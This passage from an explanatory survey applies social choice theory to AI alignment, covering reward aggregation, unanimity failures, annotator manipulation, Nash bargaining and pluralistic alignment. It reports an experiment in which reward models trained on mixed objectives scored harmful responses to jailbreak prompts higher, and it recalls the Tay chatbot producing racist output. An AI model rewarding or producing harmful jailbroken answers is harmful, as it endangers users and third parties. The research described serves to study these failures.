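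Hidden context can also come from the instructions that annotators receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some comparisons record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They trained reward models on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. They then gave each reward model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

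| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model often scored the harmful response higher, probably because a jailbroken answer does what the user asked and so looks very helpful. To fix this, the team trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores, which tends to be wide when the two criteria conflict. When the team ranked responses by the low end of this range, one version of the method ranked the harmful response higher in 13.4% of pairs, and its agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%. When responses were not ranked this way, the same version favored the harmful response in 32.1% of pairs, which was worse than the ordinary combined model.

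These figures describe which answers the reward models scored higher, and the team did not use those models to train chatbots. The conflict was also partly artificial. In the original data, the applicable criterion could be predicted from the prompt, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. The experiment shows that mixing two objectives can make a reward model score harmful answers higher, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in current systems.

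### How unanimity fails

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score each response independently. Real reward models have to generalise to responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate the score from features of the response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The fitted reward can reverse a preference that all the annotators share, even if each annotator's own preferences come from a weighted sum of the same features.

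In one example, three responses have two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose 75% of annotators rank them a, b, c, and the other 25% rank them in reverse. The best-fitting weights are about (0.76, 0), which give rewards of about 1.51, 0.76 and 0. This fit is a compromise that predicts 68% of annotators prefer a to b and 82% prefer a to c, when the true figure is 75% for both.

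Now add a near-copy of each response: a′ and b′, which are a and b shifted by (−ε, 0), and c′ = (−ε, ε/2), where ε is a small number. Let the majority weight the features by (1, 4) and the minority by (−1, 0). With ε = 0.1, the best-fitting weights are about (0.71, 0.08), and the scores are as follows:

| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
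| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 1.5 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.8 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the fitted reward puts c above c′. The same happens for any smaller ε, because the fit then stays even closer to (0.76, 0). (The original proof gives the majority's weights as (1, 1), which would make the majority prefer c. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect vector and that the theorem holds once it is corrected.)

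More data of the same kind would not help, since the example already includes every annotator's full ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) offer an explanation in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Where annotators disagree, large differences in reward increase the loss, so disagreement in effect limits how large the reward model's weights can be. Comparisons between very different responses have the most influence on how the weights are set within that limit. Since c and c′ are almost identical, ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

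Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a broad class of convex loss functions, which are the easiest to minimise, and not just the Bradley–Terry loss. However, they prove only that the fit fails on some possible data. They do not measure how often deployed reward models fail, and developers often train the features along with the weights.

Thousands of annotators will almost never all agree, so unanimity may rarely matter when they supply the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant to methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a short list of written principles guides the comparisons. If we treat each principle as a voter, a method that fails unanimity can give one response a higher reward than another even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

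### Possible repairs

Ge and colleagues propose a different way to combine the rankings, based on Copeland's rule, which scores each response by how many others it beats by majority. Their version fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum of the features could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This explicit check is necessary because, as they prove, any rule that considers only which response in each pair has a majority, and has to output a weighted sum, will sometimes violate unanimity.

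In the example, the new rule returns the majority's ranking, which puts c′ above c, and it would do the same if the majority were 51% instead of 75%. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always desirable, since a compromise between the two groups might be preferable in many applications. The rule also needs good estimates of the majority and unanimous preferences, and it may find no solution if some annotators' preferences do not fit the features. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not try to outperform existing methods.

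Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model cannot guarantee unanimity either. They prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. For quadratic rewards, eight responses and three annotators are enough to make it fail. A polynomial of a higher degree could assign any rewards to those eight responses, but unanimity could still fail on a larger dataset. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on the size of their parameters, and they conjecture that it extends to transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

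Changing the data works better. The difference between the features of two responses gives each comparison a direction and a length in feature space. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, a linear reward fitted in the usual way respects unanimity, even on pairs that nobody has compared. With data this symmetric, turning the fitted weights towards an annotator's own weights always lowers that annotator's share of the loss. If the fit contradicted a unanimous preference, its weights could be turned towards everyone's at once, which would lower the total loss, so it could not have been the best fit.

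Both conditions matter, because unanimity can fail again if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but to cover all directions evenly, they might have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones. The proof also assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, which no finite dataset has. Even when all these assumptions hold, the fitted reward can contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

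Nasipuri and colleagues instead accept that a weighted sum may be unable to satisfy every unanimous and majority preference. Their method adds an adjustable correction to each response's score. It looks for weights that need only small corrections, and it also penalizes comparisons that the weights get wrong without them. The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so the developer discards them and keeps the weights.

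They tested this on data from an experiment in democratic deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. A linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss violated 17.51% of the unanimous and majority preferences, and their method violated 1.39%. Most of the improvement came from majority preferences. For unanimous ones, the violations fell from 2.24% to 0.44%. The figures cover the same comparisons used for fitting, so they do not measure how well the rewards would generalise to new responses.

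### Misreporting

All of these methods assume that annotators answer sincerely. But an annotator who knows how the developer will combine the answers may get a result they prefer by exaggerating. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two who prefer B keep it first but falsely rank C above A, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

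The other three can retaliate by claiming to prefer C to B. A then wins again with 6 points, while C gets 5 and B gets 4. The learned reward now ranks C above B, although all five annotators prefer B to C, because Borda count only respects unanimity in the preferences people report.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people but does not know what they want. Each person demonstrates a task, and the robot infers a reward from the demonstrations and acts on it. The paper applies a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose that everyone has a best way to demonstrate, whatever the others do, and that people care mostly about what the robot does afterwards. Then a robot that does not choose at random must either let one person decide or limit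 itself to two possible outcomes. Randomising helps only a little. For example, the robot could pick one person by lottery and do what that person wants, but it would then never look for a compromise.

Researchers tested the incentive to mislead a robot in a simulated 5 × 6 grid, where squares have three features that people value differently. The robot pooled one demonstration from each of two people. The second person cared about the first two features, with weights of 0.9 and 1. This person did best by being honest when the first person cared only about the first feature, but did better by giving a misleading demonstration when the first person cared only about the third.

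The best lie is easy to calculate if the robot matches the average of the demonstrations. If one person demonstrates 3, another who wants an average of 5 can get it by demonstrating 7. In a later paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give an efficient algorithm for finding such demonstrations, so a designer cannot count on manipulation being too difficult in practice.

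In the later paper, Fickinger and colleagues also propose a way to encourage honest demonstrations. Gibbard's theorem applies when demonstrations are only messages to the robot, but people are often affected by the results of what they demonstrate. For example, someone who makes dinner to show a household robot how to cook also eats that dinner. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement "collegial" if people get enough of their rewards from their own actions. Suppose rewards are whole numbers no greater than M. If people value the results of their own demonstrations more than M times as much as what the robot does later, lying always loses them more than they could gain, so honesty is the best strategy under any rule. In the grid, honesty became worthwhile once this multiple exceeded 100.

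A weight of 100 means that people care little about the robot's behaviour compared with their own, so the guarantee is strongest where they have least to gain from manipulation. Smaller weights can still help. In a vote with three voters and three options, giving people's own choices the same weight as the outcome reduced the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

Fickinger and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was making racist comments within a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender. It is harder to see how the idea would work for paid annotators, who do not have to live with the responses they choose.

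An AI that learns from honest demonstrations can also miss a good compromise. If three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another, the second option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it.

Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues studied the same problem for RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They show that under existing methods, a single dishonest annotator can make the result arbitrarily bad for total welfare. They also prove that with k annotators, any method that never rewards lying can achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their own algorithm gives only approximate protection against lying. It estimates a separate reward for each annotator and combines them with a median, which one extreme report cannot move far. If the data cover the relevant responses well enough,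 the resulting policy approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

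## Which efficient policy should be chosen, and must there be only one?

Even if a developer knew everyone's utilities exactly, several efficient policies would usually remain. Suppose a system has two principals, who each get 0 if they cannot agree on a policy, and that three policies are available:

| Policy | First principal | Second principal | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
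| A | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 |

Policies A, B and C are all efficient. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum and picks A, while the egalitarian rule maximises the minimum and picks C. B maximises Nash welfare, which is the product of the principals' gains over what each gets without an agreement (the disagreement point).

Multiplying the first principal's utilities by 0.4 doesn't change the preferences they represent, but the policies now score (4.8, 2), (3.2, 5) and (2.4, 6). C now has the highest sum and B has the highest minimum. B still has the highest Nash welfare, because every product has shrunk by the same factor.

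The sum and the minimum therefore require comparisons between people that preferences alone do not supply. For the sum, we need to know whether one unit of utility is worth as much to the first principal as to the second, but not who is better off, since adding 100 to all of one person's utilities raises every sum equally. For the minimum, we need to know who is better off. If we added 100 to all of the first principal's utilities, the second would count as worse off under every policy, and the rule would select whichever policy the second principal prefers. Nash welfare requires neither comparison, but it does require a disagreement point.

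### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash derived this rule in 1950 for two people who can agree on any available option or any lottery between options. He assumed four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the agreement is Pareto-efficient.
- **Symmetry:** if the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero point or unit of someone's utilities does not change the agreement.
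- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

Only the product rule satisfies all four, and the example shows why. By scale invariance, we can divide the first principal's utilities by 8 and the second's by 5. B becomes (1, 1), A becomes (1.5, 0.4) and C becomes (0.75, 1.2). The totals are 2 for B, 1.9 for A and 1.95 for C, so no policy or lottery has a total above 2. If every pair of non-negative utilities with a total of up to 2 were available, the problem would be symmetric between the principals, and (1, 1) would be the only choice that satisfies both efficiency and symmetry. B is still available when we remove the extra options, so by independence it remains the choice.

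Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom in 1975. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here, that means an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of A, which gives each side 73% of its maximum gain.

For a fixed set of options, Nash's rule is consistent with Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum, because B also has the highest weighted sum if the weights are 1/8 and 1/5. But these weights depend on which options are available, whereas Harsanyi's have to stay the same.

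The result also depends on the disagreement point. If the first principal could get 6 without an agreement, the products of the gains would be 12 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, so A would win. A country that is close to building its own powerful AI system could use this to demand more from a shared one. It could also gain by making its rival's disagreement point worse. For the users of a chatbot, the disagreement point is not obvious. It could be the previous model or no chatbot at all.

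### Bargaining between moral theories

A single person who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem. In 2009, Nick Bostrom described an approach he had developed with Toby Ord, in which the person imagines a "moral parliament". Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates negotiate over what to do.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt develop a version of this idea in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2023). They use a form of Nash's rule that raises each theory's gain to the power of its probability. If the two principals above were theories with probabilities of 80% and 20%, A would score 12^0.8 × 2^0.2, or about 8.4. B would score 7.3 and C would score 6, so the person would choose A.

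The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is calculated by multiplying each theory's valuation of an option by the theory's probability and adding up the results. This requires a common scale for all the theories. It also allows a theory with a probability of 1% to determine the decision if the stakes are thousands of times higher under that theory than under the others. Multiplying a theory's valuations by a thousand does not affect the choice under Nash's rule.

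With that protection, Nash's rule also ignores how much is at stake under each theory. If a choice is trivial under one theory and a matter of life and death under another, we might want the second to count for more. Theories also have no natural disagreement point, because they cannot leave the bargaining as a person could.

Another objection is that the outcome depends on how we group decisions. Suppose one theory gives most weight to what someone eats and another to how much they donate. Bargaining over both matters at once allows a trade in which each theory gets its way on the matter it weights more heavily. This trade is impossible if the two matters are settled separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is the better approach.

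### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the egalitarian rule to language models. They assume that annotators belong to a few groups with different preferences, but that the developer does not know who belongs to which group. Their algorithm repeatedly assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best explains that annotator's choices, then refits each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it. It then trains the language model to maximise the expected reward of whichever group is doing worst, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

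The paper also proves a lower bound on how far a single fitted reward must be from a group's own reward. The bound is proportional to the share of comparisons that come from everyone else. Other things being equal, it is nine times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the comparisons as for one that supplies 90%. In an experiment with film reviews, where the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted concise text, a model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small by today's standards.

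This method avoids a problem described earlier because it uses the minimum of the groups' expected rewards rather than the expected minimum. Given a choice between a certain (4, 4) and a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10), it picks the coin flip, which both groups prefer. But it gives up Harsanyi's premise that choices maximise expected utility, since it can prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results.

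A more practical problem is that finding the minimum requires knowing which group is worse off. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same number to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the fit. Which group counts as the worst off then depends on where the developer sets each group's zero point.

Nash welfare avoids some of this difficulty, but only if the developer can choose a disagreement point. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Huiying Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for a training method that learns a separate reward for each party and then maximises Nash welfare.

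*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes "Nash learning from human feedback", a method for finding a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. The name refers to Nash's equilibrium in game theory, not to his bargaining solution.

### What comparisons can reveal about welfare

All these rules need information that standard training data may not contain. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half of the annotators and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response has a higher minimum and higher Nash welfare. If each annotator makes one comparison, each response wins half the time, just as it would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related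 ambiguity about whether annotators disagree because their preferences differ or because the developer made them choose when they had no clear preference.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out how much more a developer would need to ask. Their model again treats each person's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features. Each person's weights form a vector of length one. The developer can sample from a large population and, for any direction in feature space, can find a pair of responses that differ in that direction.

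Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Each time someone prefers the first response, the developer records how its features differ from those of the second. If the questions cover all directions evenly, each person's average record points in the same direction as their weights, and these averages all have the same length. Averaging them over people therefore reveals the population's average weights, which are all that is needed to apply the utilitarian rule.

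This seems to contradict *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which proves that a developer cannot learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons when preferences differ. The two results are compatible because Ge and colleagues assume how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's. They give everyone's weights the same length, so nobody can care more overall than anyone else.

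Even with that assumption, one comparison per person cannot reveal how unequal the results would be. Suppose half of a population wants longer answers and half wants shorter ones, but nobody cares about formality. In another population, people split the same way over formality and nobody cares about length. Any single question that involves both features divides each population 50/50. But suppose the developer asks each person two questions:

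- Do you prefer a long, formal answer or a short, informal one?
- Do you prefer a long, informal answer or a short, formal one?

In the first population, each person picks the long answer both times or the short answer both times. In the second, each person picks one of each. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, two comparisons per person are always enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. One comparison can be enough if people say yes only when their preference is strong.

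A developer who knows the whole distribution can take inequality into account. Nash welfare requires everyone's utility to be positive, and the proven approximation works only if the range of possible utilities is known. If the highest possible utility is four times the lowest, statistics up to the third order (averages of products of up to three weights) determine the average logarithm of utility to within 0.01. But the proven upper bound on the number of people needed to estimate third-order statistics grows with roughly the eleventh power of the number of features if each person answers two questions, and with only about the square if each answers three.

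There is a simpler obstacle too. Developers often discard annotators' identities, so they cannot tell which answers came from the same person.

Without extra information, a developer can still limit how bad the result is. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a number η that measures how consistently they choose the response they like more. According to results reviewed by Halpern and colleagues, when η is large, no method with one comparison per annotator can guarantee more than about 2/η of the highest possible average utility. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit, while standard RLHF without a penalty for changing the model can guarantee at most about 1/η. The guarantees get worse as annotators become more consistent because someone who always picks the response they like more reveals nothing about how much more they like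 it.

### Trade-offs between objectives

Developers also draw Pareto frontiers between objectives, using a policy's score on each objective in place of each person's utility. For example, a chatbot that refuses anything risky may be less harmful but also less helpful than one that answers every question. Developers usually find policies on this frontier by training on a weighted sum of the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, but every new set of weights requires another training run.

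Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation in *Rewarded Soups* (2023). They train one model on each reward, starting from the same pretrained model, and then average the models' parameters. With two rewards, two training runs produce a range of compromises, because the developer can vary each model's weight in the average. In tests on text generation, image generation and simulated movement, the averaged models usually did better than a straight-line trade-off between the two originals, and often came close to models trained directly on the weighted rewards. These results aren't guaranteed, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging can fail if training has moved the models too far apart.

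*MPO* (2025) mixes the trained models' output probabilities instead of their parameters, which has a firmer theoretical basis. In the standard setup, the ideal policy for a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(βr(y))

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability for response y and β controls how strongly training favours high rewards. If we raise one ideal policy's probabilities to the power λ and the other's to the power 1 − λ, multiply them and rescale, we get exactly the ideal policy for the reward λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂. This holds for the probabilities of whole responses. Mixing the models one word at a time is only an approximation.

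A person comparing two options may be unwilling to trade one objective for another. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two options are incomparable, for example because one car journey is faster and the other is safer. Incomparability differs from indifference. If two journeys were equally good, making one of them a minute faster would make it better, but two incomparable journeys could remain incomparable after the same change. A single reward cannot represent this, because it always scores one option higher or gives both the same score. Drago and colleagues therefore learn one reward per objective. They also prove that fitting any model of such answers that meets their basic requirements is a non-convex problem, so an algorithm can get stuck on a poor solution.

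A policy can be efficient with respect to a set of objectives but inefficient with respect to the people it serves. Suppose three policies score (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8) on helpfulness and harmlessness. All three are on the frontier between these objectives, but if everyone cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness, everyone prefers the first policy and the other two are inefficient. A policy can also be efficient for people but not for the objectives, if the objectives leave out something people care about. For example, a policy that scores (4, 4) is worse than (5, 5) on both objectives, but it may be the best one for people who find its language easier to read.

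### Describing a model by its effects on people

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a model by what it does for each person. Each choice the model will face between two responses gives a vector, which is the first response's features minus the second's, multiplied by (p − 1/2), where p is the model's probability of picking the first. The average of these vectors over all such choices is the model's "impact vector". If a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, their welfare, compared with choosing at random, is the sum of the impact vector's entries, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

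For example, suppose the features are length and formality, and the impact vector is (0.3, −0.1). The model then tends to choose longer and less formal responses. Someone who likes both features equally, with weights of (1, 1), gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Someone with weights of (−1, 2) gets −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, so random choices would serve them better.

The possible impact vectors form a convex set, and each person's welfare is linear in the vector. A developer can therefore maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum level, as long as some model can meet all the guarantees. The solution is the same as if the developer gave extra weight to the people whose guarantees would otherwise fail. If the minimum is set as high as possible, this becomes the egalitarian rule, with total welfare breaking ties between policies that are equally good for the worst-off person.

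The paper applies this to 2,387 annotators who compared chatbot responses. Both the model that maximised total welfare and standard RLHF left some of them worse off than random choices would. Guarantees removed the worst results but lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. These results rely on only 15 features and on separate estimates of each person's preferences. The guarantees may not hold if the features miss something important or if the model is asked different questions in use.

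### Serving people separately

In the example at the start of this section, the principals had to share a policy. If the first could have A and the second could have C, their utilities would be (12, 6), which is better than they would get from any of the three shared policies. When an answer affects only the person who asked for it, a developer may not need to aggregate different people's utilities.

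Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024):

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
- A steerable pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

These suit different uses. If 70% of a population would answer yes to a question, a model that says yes 70% of the time could help simulate a survey, but it would give a random answer to a user who wants advice. Presenting a range of views avoids that, although someone still has to decide which views are reasonable.

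In 2025, Daniel Halpern and colleagues proposed representing disagreement with a small ensemble of reward models, fitted so that the share of models that score one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. This does not require dividing annotators into groups. But the example of length and formality shows that very different ensembles can match the same shares, so the reward models need not correspond to any real group of people.

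Personalisation gives each user their own reward function. Since most users provide little data, developers typically learn a few reward components from everyone's data and then estimate how much each user cares about each component. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against treating humanity's combined preferences as the goal, even for systems that affect many people. Finding and maximising those preferences would take an unrealistic amount of computation. No developer with a realistic chance of building such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial, and building it would concentrate enormous power. The paper instead proposes that people negotiate standards for each kind of AI system. An assistant could serve its user's interests within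 limits that protect others, and a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. Copyright holders might get a veto over the use of their work even if most users would enjoy the copies.

Agreeing on a rule seems more realistic than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences, since people can support the same rule for different reasons. If they cannot agree, they can often use separate systems and lose only the benefits of cooperation.

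Some decisions need a single answer. A hospital with one kidney cannot give it to two patients, and a chatbot that helps one user build a weapon endangers people who never chose its settings. The paper accepts that disagreement is more dangerous when a system does great harm to others. In those cases, the parties have to negotiate one policy, and those who would fare best without an agreement can demand the most. The paper suggests that a fair agreement might require a fair starting position, or reasons that nobody could reasonably reject, but it does not choose between them.
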